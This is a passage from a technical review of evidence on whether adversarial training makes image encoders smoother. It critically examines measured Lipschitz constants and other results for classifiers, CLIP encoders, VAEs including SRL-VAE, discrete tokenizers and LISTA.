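Yang and colleagues conclude that enforcing local smoothness, at least with these methods, appears to hurt generalisation. Their MNIST results are an exception. With the larger of two networks, TRADES at β = 6 had a Lipschitz constant of 1.36, compared with 23.06 for ordinary training and 6.09 for adversarial training. Its generalisation gap was 0.02 points, compared with 0.49 and 0.50, and its test accuracy of 99.59% was the highest of the ten models. But ordinary training reached 99.51%, a difference of eight images out of 10,000, and the gap narrowed mostly because training accuracy fell from 100% to 99.61%. With the smaller network, TRADES at β = 6 had a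 slightly negative gap because its training accuracy had dropped to 97.50%.

Gradient regularisation on Restricted ImageNet is another exception. Its constant was 36 times lower than that of ordinary training and its gap was the smallest in the table, but its test accuracy was also the lowest.

The experiments with dropout separate smoothness from the gap more directly. Dropout switches off random units during training, which usually helps a network generalise. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

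| Training | Lipschitz without dropout | With dropout | Gap without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 31.59 | 16.33 | 14.51 |
| Self-training, weight 2 | 23.80 | 34.45 | 15.86 | 14.00 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 14.69 | 14.23 | 12.59 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 8.13 | 14.47 | 11.91 |

The gap narrowed in all four cases, but the constant rose in two of them. In Yang and colleagues' tables, dropout raised the constant for adversarial training and self-training on CIFAR-10, and slightly for ordinary training on SVHN (from 149.82 to 152.38), although they write at one point that it lowers the constant of all methods. On SVHN, dropout made all the robust networks smoother and reduced the gap of adversarial training from 5.11 points to slightly below zero.

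Some of these differences could be noise, because each number comes from a single training run. The search itself is quite repeatable, giving 23.15 and 22.92 in two tables for the same self-trained CIFAR-10 network. Training seems to vary much more. For SVHN, the paper lists two adversarially trained networks without dropout, one with a constant of 16.51 and a gap of 5.11, the other with a constant of 13.03 and a gap of 2.75. The 20% rise with dropout on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the difference between these two constants, but the 16-fold fall from ordinary to adversarial training is far larger.

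The networks are large enough to be both robust and accurate. When Yang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture on the test images as well, it reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This result shows what the architecture can represent but does not measure generalisation.

### Later measurements of other kinds

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also used a PGD search to measure local Lipschitz constants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it reports the largest ratio from ten runs instead of an average over images. Adversarial training methods again had smaller constants than ordinary training. The paper's proposed method had by far the smallest constant on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 its constant was relatively large, yet it had the highest accuracy on the worst-case inputs, so ranking methods by constant and by robustness gives different orders on this dataset too.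 The paper calls its constants upper bounds, but a search can only produce a lower bound.

A certified bound would be stronger evidence than a search. Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison doesn't provide one for adversarial training, because they trained their more robust digit classifier using a Jacobian penalty rather than adversarial inputs.

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) measures the code itself, but again with a different kind of training. Its loss penalises an embedding network when the distance between the codes of an input and a copy with added Gaussian noise exceeds 0.032 times the distance between the two inputs. After training, the average ratio of code distance to input distance was 0.028 on MNIST, where 25% of pairs exceeded the limit, and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, where 95% did. The noise is random, so the worst-case ratios must be at least as high as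 these averages. Even training an encoder directly for smoothness may not make it as smooth as intended.

### The layer before the class scores

Yang and colleagues measured only the final outputs. A classifier's loss constrains only a few directions of the code that produces those outputs, so whether the code also becomes less sensitive needs a separate test. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran an early one in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on Restricted ImageNet with and without PGD adversarial training, using a Euclidean budget of 3, and treated the last layer before the class scores as the code $R(x)$.

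They picked two unrelated photographs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and searched for a change to $x_1$ that would give it the code of $x_2$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le s} \; \frac{\|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2}{\|R(x_2)\|_2}$$

In the ordinary network, a small $\delta$ that left the photograph still looking like $x_1$ to a person could move the code most of the way between two unrelated images. This is about as sensitive as an encoder can be relative to the spread of its codes. In the adversarially trained network, the search could not get close to the target code until $s$ was much larger than the training budget. Shrinking all codes by a constant factor would not produce this result, because the measure divides by the length of the target code.

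This is good evidence of lower sensitivity, but it is not a Lipschitz constant. The search moves the code towards one chosen target, and the code might move much more easily in another direction. The search also has to match all 2,048 numbers in the code at once. With nine classes, at most eight directions in the code affect the loss, and resistance in those directions alone could keep the search from reaching the target.

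A companion experiment makes that explanation less likely. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the search with practically no limit on $\delta$, starting from another photograph or from noise. The resulting image resembled the target when they used the adversarially trained network, even if the target's class was absent from training, but usually still resembled the starting point when they used the ordinary network. If the robust code had kept many directions that respond strongly to meaningless pixel patterns, the search would probably have matched the target along those directions without producing a recognisable image.

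Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images from 98.01% to 92.39% on Restricted ImageNet and from 76.13% to 57.90% on the full ImageNet.

### Codes of adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders

CLIP's image encoder gives a more direct test, because researchers have fine-tuned it with both kinds of attack. TeCoA uses attacks on the classification of images against text descriptions, and FARE uses attacks on the code. *Robust CLIP* fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder with each method for two epochs on ImageNet, using attack budgets of 2 and 4 brightness levels. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

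The paper then measured how far the codes of 500 ImageNet validation images lay from the original CLIP's codes for the same clean images. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the squared distance without an attack. $L_{\text{adv}}$, which is FARE's training loss, is the largest squared distance that an attack within the budget can reach.

The attack took 100 steps with a budget of 4 levels. The average $L_{\text{adv}}$ was 903.8 for the original CLIP, 335.0 for TeCoA and 81.9 for FARE, with TeCoA and FARE both trained at 4 levels. $L_{\text{adv}}$ reflects both how far the attack moves the code and how far the code had already drifted from the original during fine-tuning, so it does not measure sensitivity alone. The average $L_{\text{clean}}$ was 292.7 for TeCoA, so drift alone could account for most of its $L_{\text{adv}}$.

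The triangle inequality allows a partial separation. The largest distance an attack can move a code from the encoder's own clean code is at most $\sqrt{L_{\text{adv}}} + \sqrt{L_{\text{clean}}}$ and at least the difference between the two roots. Applied to the averages, this limits the root-mean-square shift:

| Encoder | Drift of the clean code | Distance from the original code under attack | Possible shift from its own clean code |
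|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| TeCoA, 2 levels | 15.4 | 17.4 | 2.0 to 32.8 |
| TeCoA, 4 levels | 17.1 | 18.3 | 1.2 to 35.4 |
| FARE, 2 levels | 5.7 | 10.2 | 4.5 to 15.9 |
| FARE, 4 levels | 6.9 | 9.0 | 2.2 to 15.9 |

FARE reduced the worst-case shift of the code by at least 47%, provided that the attack came close to finding the worst perturbation. For TeCoA, the same measurements are compatible with both a very smooth encoder and one slightly more sensitive than the original. Measuring the shift from each encoder's own clean code would have distinguished these two cases.

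Part of TeCoA's drift may be harmless for its own task. Its loss uses cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of the code, so, as *Robust CLIP* points out, fine-tuning can stretch or shrink each code by any amount without affecting the loss. These changes in length matter for systems such as LLaVA, a language model that takes CLIP codes as input, because they use the codes without normalising them.

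Random noise gives some evidence that TeCoA's encoder is smoother too. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, added uniform noise $n$ to clean images from 16 datasets and computed the relative shift

$$\tau = \frac{\|E(x + n) - E(x)\|_2}{\|E(x)\|_2}.$$

Adversarial fine-tuning with TeCoA, FARE and PMG-AFT, a variant of TeCoA that uses the original CLIP as a guide, significantly reduced $\tau$, the distance that random noise moves an image's code divided by the code's length. Noise tests sensitivity in a typical direction, so this result complements the worst-case measurements in *Robust CLIP*. Dividing by the code's length corrects for a uniform change of scale, but not for a large component that all codes share. Such a component would make $\tau$ small even if noise moved a code far relative to the differences between images.

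Xing and colleagues also found that in ordinary CLIP, the codes of adversarial images move less than those of clean images under weak noise, but much more under strong noise. An attacked image therefore looks unusually stable if it is tested only at a low noise level. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) repeated the test on encoders trained with FARE, using attacks of 100 PGD steps at 4 levels on eight datasets. The codes of clean and adversarial images now moved by nearly the same amount at every noise strength, and the same was true of DeltaCLIP, another adversarially trained model. The paper concludes that adversarial training removes the small flat basins in which attacked images lie in ordinary CLIP. If that is right, the training changed the encoder in a whole neighbourhood of each image, not only at the clean image itself.

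### The price in clean accuracy

CLIP can classify images into categories it was never explicitly trained on, by comparing the image's code with the codes of written descriptions. Drift in the codes damages this ability. In the experiments of *Robust CLIP*, average clean accuracy on 13 such datasets fell as follows:

| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on 13 other datasets | Same average under attack at 4 levels |
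|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 levels | 80.2 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2 levels | 74.2 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4 levels | 75.2 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4 levels | 70.4 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

TeCoA improved clean accuracy on ImageNet, whose labels it trains on, but lost 13 to 19 points on average on the other datasets. FARE lost less on those datasets because it trains the encoder to match the original encoder's output. Some datasets had much larger drops than the average. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten categories, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% for FARE at 4 levels, not far above chance.

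Fine-tuning may itself cause some of the damage, even on clean images. The comparison by Xing and colleagues includes an encoder labelled CLIP-FT, which gained no robustness and so presumably saw only clean images. Its average accuracy over 16 datasets was 55.80%, against 61.51% for the original CLIP, 51.02% for FARE and 40.25% for TeCoA. Further training on one narrow dataset could therefore explain more than half of the accuracy that FARE lost, but only about a quarter of what TeCoA lost.

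### Attempts to keep the codes in place

Several newer methods try to make the encoder robust with less drift. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that FARE's clean accuracy drops sharply early in training when the budget is as large as 8 or 10 levels. They keep FARE's adversarial loss but add a limit on how far each clean code may move:

$$\|E(x) - E_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2 \le \rho \, \|E_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2$$

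A small auxiliary network sets each image's penalty for breaking the limit, and training raises the penalty where the code has drifted too far. With a smaller CLIP encoder than the one in *Robust CLIP* and a budget of 4 levels, the method averaged 50.2% accuracy on the 13 other datasets, compared with 44.7% for FARE and 64.0% for the original encoder. Its accuracy under attack at the same budget was also higher than FARE's, at 22.5% compared with 18.2%.

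The improvement was larger for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. For its small version and a training budget of 8 levels, ImageNet accuracy was 75.1% with LORE and 55.1% with FARE. LORE was also more robust at every attack strength tested. Attacking the code therefore need not cause a large loss of clean accuracy, at least when the encoder starts from good codes.

Khodabandeh and colleagues also prove that the limit keeps the cosine similarity between an image's code and any text code within $2\sqrt{\rho}$ of its original value. One of their experiments uses $\rho = 0.1$, which allows a change of up to 0.63. Cosine similarity only ranges from -1 to 1, so this bound is too loose to protect a classification by itself, and the good accuracy must come from how the training behaves in practice.

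On ImageNet-C, which applies common corruptions to photographs, the FARE encoder trained at 2 levels was much less accurate than the original CLIP. LORE lost much less accuracy, and even beat the original on images with JPEG compression artefacts. Lower sensitivity to small worst-case perturbations thus did not make the FARE encoder more accurate on corrupted images, probably because it had already lost accuracy on clean images.

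*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) changes what the adversary attacks. It criticises methods like TeCoA for using one fixed sentence per class, such as "A photo of a dog". A perturbation that pushes an image's code away from that sentence may not push it away from "a barking animal". By the chain rule, each sentence sets its own direction $g$ in the code, and training penalises sensitivity only along the directions it uses. The paper instead trains against several richer descriptions of each class, which should penalise sensitivity along more directions, though still only those set by the descriptions.

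*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on web images perturbed to increase its original training loss, which matches images to their captions. Adding a penalty on shifts in the image code markedly improved clean accuracy. PMG-AFT had reported no benefit from a penalty on the codes and a clear benefit from one on the class scores. The two methods differ in both training data and loss, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

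Lower sensitivity doesn't have to make the codes less informative. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied FARE and TeCoA to three further encoders, two vision transformers and a convolutional network, and used the distance between codes to measure how different two images look. It reports that the robust encoders can do this better than the originals. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) extended adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP's text encoder and found that this made it easier to reconstruct a sentence from its code by direct optimisation. This matches what Engstrom and colleagues (2019) saw with images.

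## Does adversarial training smooth the latent space of an autoencoder?

Adversarial training seems to make the encoders of small VAEs much less sensitive, provided that the adversary attacks the latent code. Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for the much larger autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, where the evidence consists of plots and image-quality scores that have other possible explanations.

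### Why a VAE's encoder is less smooth than its decoder

Cemgil and colleagues motivated their smooth encoders with a toy VAE in which inputs and codes both come from short finite lists. If input $x_i$ occurs $s_i$ times among $N$ training examples, the VAE loss is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_i \frac{s_i}{N} \sum_j q(z_j \mid x_i) \log \frac{q(z_j \mid x_i)}{p(x_i \mid z_j)\, p(z_j)}.$$

An input that never occurs has $s_i = 0$, so its term vanishes. In the toy model, the encoder's output for such an input kept its random initial value. The model fitted the data well and its decoder was smooth, but its encoder was not. A real encoder shares its weights across inputs, so training changes its output on unseen images, but the loss still doesn't constrain that output.

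The decoder is smoother because it trains on noisy codes. It receives random draws from the posterior and has to turn all of them into the same image. If every draw decodes to within a distance $B$ of the image, any two draws decode to within $2B$ of each other. In a code of $d$ numbers with posterior standard deviation $\sigma$, two draws typically lie $\sigma\sqrt{2d}$ apart. The decoded image therefore changes by at most about

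$$\frac{2B}{\sigma\sqrt{2d}}$$

per unit of distance between such draws. With $B = 2$, $d = 64$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this is 0.7. Cemgil and colleagues derive a bound of the same form. It does not cover codes much closer together than typical draws, and it weakens as the posterior narrows. With $\sigma = 0.01$ the same calculation gives 35. The tiny KL weights of some latent diffusion autoencoders allow very narrow posteriors, so their decoders probably get much less smoothing from this mechanism.

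### Attacking the posterior

Cemgil and colleagues add an attack to every training step. For each image $x$, PGD looks for the nearby image $x'$ whose posterior lies furthest from that of $x$ in Wasserstein distance:

$$x' = x + \arg\max_{\|d\|_p \le \epsilon} W\left(q(z \mid x),\, q(z \mid x + d)\right)$$

The encoder then minimises the sum of the usual VAE loss on $x$, a term that keeps the code of $x'$ near the prior, and an entropy-regularised Wasserstein distance between the two posteriors, weighted by a coupling strength $\gamma$. If the posterior has the same variance for every input, the weighted distance reduces, up to a constant, to $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\mu(x) - \mu(x')\|_2^2$, where $\mu$ is the posterior mean. This is the code-based attack described earlier, applied to a VAE.

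The decoder never trains on $x'$, and its gradient has the same form as in an ordinary VAE, so the method doesn't teach the model to generate perturbed images. The decoder can still adapt to a changed encoder, so in principle the encoder could shrink the codes and the decoder could scale them back up. The prior term penalises this heavily here because it has its full weight.

Cemgil and colleagues argue that this training lowers the encoder's local Lipschitz constant. They assume that the variance is constant, that PGD finds the worst perturbation, and that this perturbation uses the whole budget. The attack then maximises the distance the code moves, and training reduces that distance divided by $\epsilon$. But the ratio of code movement to perturbation size can be largest much closer to the image, as with $\tanh(10x)$ earlier, so training against even a perfect attack would only partly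 control the Lipschitz constant. They did not measure the constant before and after training.

### What survives an attack on CelebA

They measured sensitivity indirectly, through classification. After training the autoencoder, they froze the encoder and fitted a linear classifier to the posterior means, without adversarial training at this stage. They then attacked the combined encoder and classifier using 100 PGD steps and 10 restarts.

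On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "bald", they repeated this for 17 labels. The attack reduced every classifier on ordinary VAE codes to 0% accuracy. The results for the smooth encoder varied enormously, as this selection shows (accuracies in percent):

| Label | VAE, clean | Smooth encoder, clean | VAE, attacked | Smooth encoder, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
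| Bald | 97.8 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 86.5 |
| Moustache | 96.1 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| Straight hair | 79.1 | 78.7 | 0.0 | 77.3 |
| Blond hair | 92.4 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 53.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6 | 95.7 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| Wavy hair | 71.4 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Smiling | 82.7 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Lipstick | 79.2 | 80.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Average of all 17 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 43.2 |

Robustness did not reduce clean accuracy on average. But robust accuracy was highest for labels that apply to few faces. Only about 2% of the faces in CelebA are bald, so a classifier that always answered "not bald" would be right about 98% of the time, and no attack could change its answer. The baldness classifier may reach its 86.5% robust accuracy largely by favouring "not bald". Roughly half the faces are smiling and roughly half wear lipstick, and on these two labels the smooth encoder was barely better than the VAE.

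Unequal labels can't explain the whole difference, because the VAE's classifiers had the same labels and still fell to zero. The smooth encoder's codes must move less than the VAE's, at least along the directions these classifiers use. How much less is unclear, because a classifier's prediction flips whenever the shift exceeds its margin by any amount.

The attacks that succeeded also looked different. To make the VAE's classifier detect a moustache, the attack added noise without visible structure. Against the smooth encoder, it added a pattern recognisable as a beard, and the decoder reconstructed a man with a beard and moustache. Engstrom and colleagues similarly found that they could match the codes of robust classifiers only by visibly changing the image.

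Cemgil and colleagues also tested the role of the adversary on a version of MNIST with coloured digits, using the same training procedure but choosing $x'$ at random instead of with PGD. Robust accuracy was slightly higher than the VAE's but far below that of adversarial selection. This fits the earlier point that random perturbations mostly miss the most sensitive directions. Longer PGD searches during training also improved robust accuracy, up to the 20 steps they tried on this dataset. Training against attacks as strong as those in the test would have taken too much compute, so they don't know whether the improvement would have continued.

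### The price in image quality

Two other groups trained smooth encoders as a baseline for their own methods, and both found slightly worse images. Irobe, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data*, compared reconstructions on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Image Quality for Robustness is not Necessary*, compared generated images on four datasets:

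| Dataset | Images scored | Plain VAE | Smooth encoder | Saseendran's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reconstructed | 21.77 | 22.43 | – |
| Fashion-MNIST | Reconstructed | 50.34 | 52.90 | – |
| MNIST | Generated | 43.21 | 47.34 | 39.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Generated | 70.22 | 72.29 | 64.89 |
| SVHN | Generated | 58.98 | 61.28 | 38.89 |
| CelebA | Generated | 69.48 | 72.68 | 51.98 |

The numbers are FIDs, where lower is better, and the smooth encoder's were 3% to 10% higher in all six comparisons. On reconstructed MNIST digits, the difference is about the size of the variation between training runs, so that comparison alone would be weak evidence. Clean classification accuracy hardly changed in the runs of Irobe and colleagues, from 91.45% to 91.44% on MNIST and from 76.33% to 77.02% on Fashion-MNIST. When they attacked the codes directly, the smooth encoder lost much of its robustness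 on Fashion-MNIST under strong attacks.

Their study suggests that training on perturbed data can make an encoder more sensitive to noise. They trained a plain VAE on clean digits and copies with Gaussian noise, then measured the squared distance between the codes of a clean test digit and its noisy copy. The average was 3.24, compared with 0.89 for a VAE that had never trained on noise. Part of the difference could come from a change in the scale of the codes, which the comparison doesn't correct for. But a larger shift is plausible, because this VAE has to reproduce noisy digits with their noise. The loss therefore rewards the encoder for recording the noise, and it has no term that pulls the two codes together.

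Saseendran and colleagues used a different method to get smoother codes. Their encoder outputs a single code for each input instead of a distribution, and the loss pushes the codes of the whole dataset to fit a mixture of Gaussians. One term of the loss is based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for whether a sample comes from a given distribution, and compares the cumulative distribution of the codes with that of the mixture in each dimension. A second term matches the covariances.

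The adversarial part uses a one-step attack that moves the code as far as possible and takes less computation than PGD. The perturbed codes must fit the same mixture as the clean ones, but a perturbed code could still land in a different Gaussian from its clean counterpart. Two further terms therefore keep each pair together. One compares the cumulative distributions of clean and perturbed codes, and the other pushes the correlation between them towards a chosen strength $\alpha$, where $\alpha = 1$ would make the two codes identical.

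Their model has a much lower FID than the VAE on all four datasets, but adversarial training isn't the reason. An ablation on MNIST shows this. Its similarity score compares the reconstruction of a clean image with the reconstruction after an attack designed to do the most damage, and 1 means that the two look the same:

| Model | Similarity, small attack | Similarity, large attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
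| Mixture prior, no adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.30 | 38.89 |
| With perturbed codes fitted to the prior | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.16 |
| With clean and perturbed codes also tied together | 0.92 | 0.69 | 39.37 |

The model without adversarial training had the best FID. Adding attacks during training made the model much more robust but worsened FID by about half a point. This supports the paper's title, at least on handwritten digits, but not the stronger idea that robustness itself improves the images. There is no such ablation on the harder datasets, so the effects of the mixture prior and the adversarial training can't be separated there.

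Saseendran and colleagues also warn that the success of attacks on the code may not be comparable across their models, because each regulariser changes the scale of the codes. Their similarity scores are computed on decoded images, which avoids this problem, but they measure the encoder and decoder together. A linear decoder that halves every change in the code would improve the score as much as an encoder that halves every change in the image.

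### SRL-VAE

The autoencoders so far are small and trained from scratch. Lee and colleagues instead fine-tuned the pretrained autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, and called the result SRL-VAE, for Smooth Robust Latent VAE. Their adversary attacks the reconstruction:

$$\min_E \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{rec}}\left(x,\, D(E(x + \delta))\right)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, measured against the clean image, and only the encoder's weights change. Lee and colleagues add an "originality loss", which keeps the new encoder's codes close to those of the original encoder. This loss and the unchanged decoder are useful together because an existing image generator depends on the original codes and decoder.

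The objective mixes several goals. Write $r = D(E(x)) - x$ for the error on the clean image, and $J_E$ and $J_D$ for the Jacobians of encoder and decoder. If the error is a squared distance and the perturbation is small, the attacked loss is approximately

$$\|r\|_2^2 \;+\; 2\, r^\top J_D J_E\, \delta \;+\; \|J_D J_E\, \delta\|_2^2.$$

The first term is reconstruction training on clean images. The other two penalise sensitivity only in the decoded output. As with a classifier's later layers, changes to the code that don't affect the frozen decoder's output are not penalised. The originality loss may limit this, depending on how strongly it applies to perturbed images.

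The training also requires the encoder to remove perturbations, not just avoid amplifying them. An autoencoder that copied every input exactly would have $J_D J_E$ equal to the identity matrix, and its output would contain the perturbation unchanged. The loss would penalise this because the target is the clean image. SRL-VAE is therefore a kind of denoising autoencoder whose noise an adversary chooses. A perturbation of 8 levels in every pixel value, copied exactly, would have a mean squared size of about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original autoencoder's clean reconstruction error is about 0.004 on the same scale, judging by its score on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. Copying alone would therefore do modest damage, and the serious failures come from perturbations that the autoencoder amplifies.

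### Better reconstructions, but from what?

On COCO, fine-tuning lowered rFID from 8.79 to 7.92. It also raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of pixel error, from 23.68 to 24.46 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error about 16% lower. LPIPS, which compares images by the features that a pretrained network extracts and is closer to human judgement than pixel error is, became slightly worse.

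These gains are unusual, since adversarial training mostly lowers performance on clean inputs. Lee and colleagues attribute them to a smoother latent space. But the encoder was also trained further on reconstruction with the decoder frozen, which alone could have improved the scores. If the new loss gives more weight to pixel error than the original loss did, we would expect the higher PSNR and slightly worse LPIPS that they observed.

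Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a control encoder fine-tuned with the same originality loss on clean images, which would show whether the adversarial images caused the improvement in rFID. Without that control, the improvement is evidence that the training method works as a whole, but weak evidence for any one part of it.

The ablation of the originality loss suggests that the attacks were not the source of the gain. Without that loss, rFID rose to 15.46, 76% worse than the original autoencoder. Adversarial training alone therefore damaged the reconstructions, and the model improved only when the loss also tied the codes to their original values. The attacks might still help once that damage is limited, but testing this would require the missing control.

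Lee and colleagues also tested whether the new codes are easier for a generator to learn. They trained a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model built on the same architecture as large language models, on each set of codes. After 10 epochs, its FID was 91.54 with the original encoder and 91.27 with SRL-VAE. Two training runs with different random seeds could easily differ by more than this 0.3%. Both scores are also very poor, since fully trained models of this type reach FIDs below 10 on ImageNet. The comparison covers only the earliest stage of training, when the images are barely recognisable. A larger benefit could still appear later, but this result provides no real evidence of one.

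### Protected pictures lose their protection

The paper's largest effect is on deliberately perturbed images. PhotoGuard adds a small perturbation to a photograph that disrupts its code or the later denoising steps, so that diffusion models can't edit it convincingly. When protected images were edited, the FID of the results fell from 221.1 with the original encoder to 68.42 with SRL-VAE. Lee and colleagues rightly count this as robustness, but it also means that people can no longer rely on PhotoGuard to prevent edits once the editor uses the new encoder.

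Artists use similar perturbations to keep models from imitating their style. Glaze, one of the best-known tools, targets the encoder of the latent diffusion model. *CAT* (2025) tests such protections by adversarially training the autoencoder to reconstruct protected images correctly, which moves their latent codes back towards those of the unprotected images. Artists have to choose the perturbation first, and anyone who later wants to use the picture can fine-tune an encoder against it, so the protection has to withstand encoders that don't exist yet.

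The PhotoGuard result is also the paper's best evidence that the encoder became less sensitive. However, if the perturbations target the original encoder, as a real user's would have to, they will usually lose some of their strength when the weights change, even if the fine-tuned encoder is just as sensitive to attacks designed for it. Measuring worst-case sensitivity requires running the attack against the fine-tuned encoder itself.

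Even the attack in SRL-VAE could miss a lot. Its gradient passes through the decoder and then the encoder, so the vanishing gradients that Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues found in large autoencoders could weaken the attack during both training and testing.

### The evidence for smoothness

Lee and colleagues support the word "smooth" in their title with plots of normalised loss surfaces, t-SNE and principal component analysis (PCA). The first two, discussed earlier, do not show how far the codes move.

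PCA is more faithful, because it projects the codes onto the two directions in which they vary most and doesn't distort distances within that plane. But the code of a single image has thousands of numbers, and the plot hides movement along all the other directions, which an adversary would have no reason to avoid. Suppose the codes have a standard deviation of 10 along the two plotted directions and 1 along each of 1,000 others. Shifting a code by 1 in each of those others would move it by about 32, which is large compared with a typical distance in the plot, but its plotted point would not move.

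Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a Lipschitz constant, a Jacobian norm, or the largest shift of the code that an attack can achieve, so there is no such number to compare before and after training. Lee and colleagues present SRL-VAE as the first adversarial training method for VAEs and don't cite Cemgil and colleagues or Saseendran and colleagues, whose attacks on the code would have provided such a measurement. Running the three-encoder comparison described earlier on a few hundred images would take little compute.

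No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment either. Based on the PhotoGuard result, my best guess is that the encoder became less sensitive to perturbations about the size of the training budget, but how much less is hard to guess. The remaining evidence comes from other kinds of encoders.

### Discrete tokenizers

In the closest later study, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two tokenizers, TiTok and UniTok. A discrete tokenizer is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a sequence of vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. The entry's number is a token, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the tokens. The version of TiTok in this study turns an image into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries.

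Their training applies FARE, the code-based method for CLIP, to the vectors before the codebook lookup, and keeps the codebook and everything after it frozen. This solves the problem of units, because the spacing of the codebook entries fixes how large a shift must be to matter. Shrinking the codes would change the tokens.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then counted how many tokens change when a 100-step attack pushes the vectors as far as it can. With a limit of 4 brightness levels, the attack changed about 126 of the 128 tokens in the original TiTok, even when a classifier using the tokens still gave the right answer. After adversarial fine-tuning with a limit of 8 levels or more, it changed 0.0 tokens on average. Taken at face value, this is the largest smoothing of an autoencoder's code reported so far.

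An average of exactly zero is suspicious, though. The classifier receives only the tokens, so a perturbation that changes no token can't change its prediction. But AutoAttack, which attacks the tokenizer and classifier together, cut accuracy from 89.6% to 48.8% at the same budget of 4 levels. That test used the same larger TiTok fine-tuned at 8 levels and a simple dataset of ten kinds of object. Perturbations that change tokens must therefore exist within the budget for many images, and the attack on the code failed to find them.

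The results for UniTok show the same gap at larger scale. These are accuracies in percent on ImageNet, with both attacks limited to 4 levels:

| Fine-tuning budget | No attack | Attack on the code | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 levels | 66.9 | 62.5 | 10.5 |
| 8 levels | 58.3 | 61.5 | 23.6 |
| 12 levels | 50.4 | 53.0 | 25.6 |
| 16 levels | 42.3 | 44.2 | 23.6 |

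The attack on the code greatly reduces accuracy with the original encoder but does little harm after fine-tuning, and in three rows it raises accuracy. AutoAttack also becomes weaker after fine-tuning, so the encoder did gain robustness, but far less than the attack on the code suggests. Masked gradients would explain this gap. Another possibility is that the largest overall shift in the code isn't the most harmful one, because the label depends on only a few directions in the code. In either case, measuring sensitivity with the same attack used in training would exaggerate how smooth the encoder became.

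The table also shows that clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points at a budget of 4 levels but by 25 points at 16 levels. AutoAttack accuracy was no higher at 16 levels than at 8.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared their label-free method with ordinary supervised adversarial training, which updates the encoder, the codebook and a classifier together. The supervised version was more robust on the task it was trained on, with 79.4% accuracy under attack compared with 64.4% for the label-free version. But when they moved its tokenizer into a model that matches images with text, clean accuracy on one retrieval task fell from 71.8% to 15.2%, while the label-free version kept 60.4%. This fits the earlier chain-rule argument, since a loss based on labels preserves only the parts of the code needed to predict those labels.

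They decoded some attacked images and found that the robust UniTok still reconstructed the right object. But they did not measure rFID or train a generator on the new tokens, so the study doesn't show whether a smoother encoder leads to better images.

### Two measured Lipschitz constants

One direct before-and-after measurement does exist for a different kind of encoder. LISTA is a network that finds a sparse code for a signal, meaning a code with few non-zero entries. It imitates a fixed number of steps of a classical algorithm, each of the form

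$$z^{t+1} = S_\lambda\left(z^t + \mu A^\top (x - A z^t)\right),$$

where $A$ maps codes back to signals, $\mu$ is a step size and $S_\lambda$ shrinks every entry towards zero. The network learns parameters such as $\mu$ and $\lambda$ from data. *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) compares the Lipschitz constant of LISTA after adversarial training with that of the standard version. The constant was smaller, although nothing in the training objective asks for this explicitly.

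The formula suggests how this can happen. The shrinkage $S_\lambda$ never enlarges a difference, so if $L_t$ is the Lipschitz constant after $t$ steps, then

$$L_{t+1} \le \|I - \mu A^\top A\|_2 \, L_t + \mu \|A\|_2.$$

Shorter steps add less to the Lipschitz constant, but with a fixed number of steps they also leave the code further from the solution. Some of the smoothness may therefore come from solving the problem less completely. LISTA's simple structure and few kinds of parameter make the measurement more trustworthy but the result harder to transfer to an image encoder.

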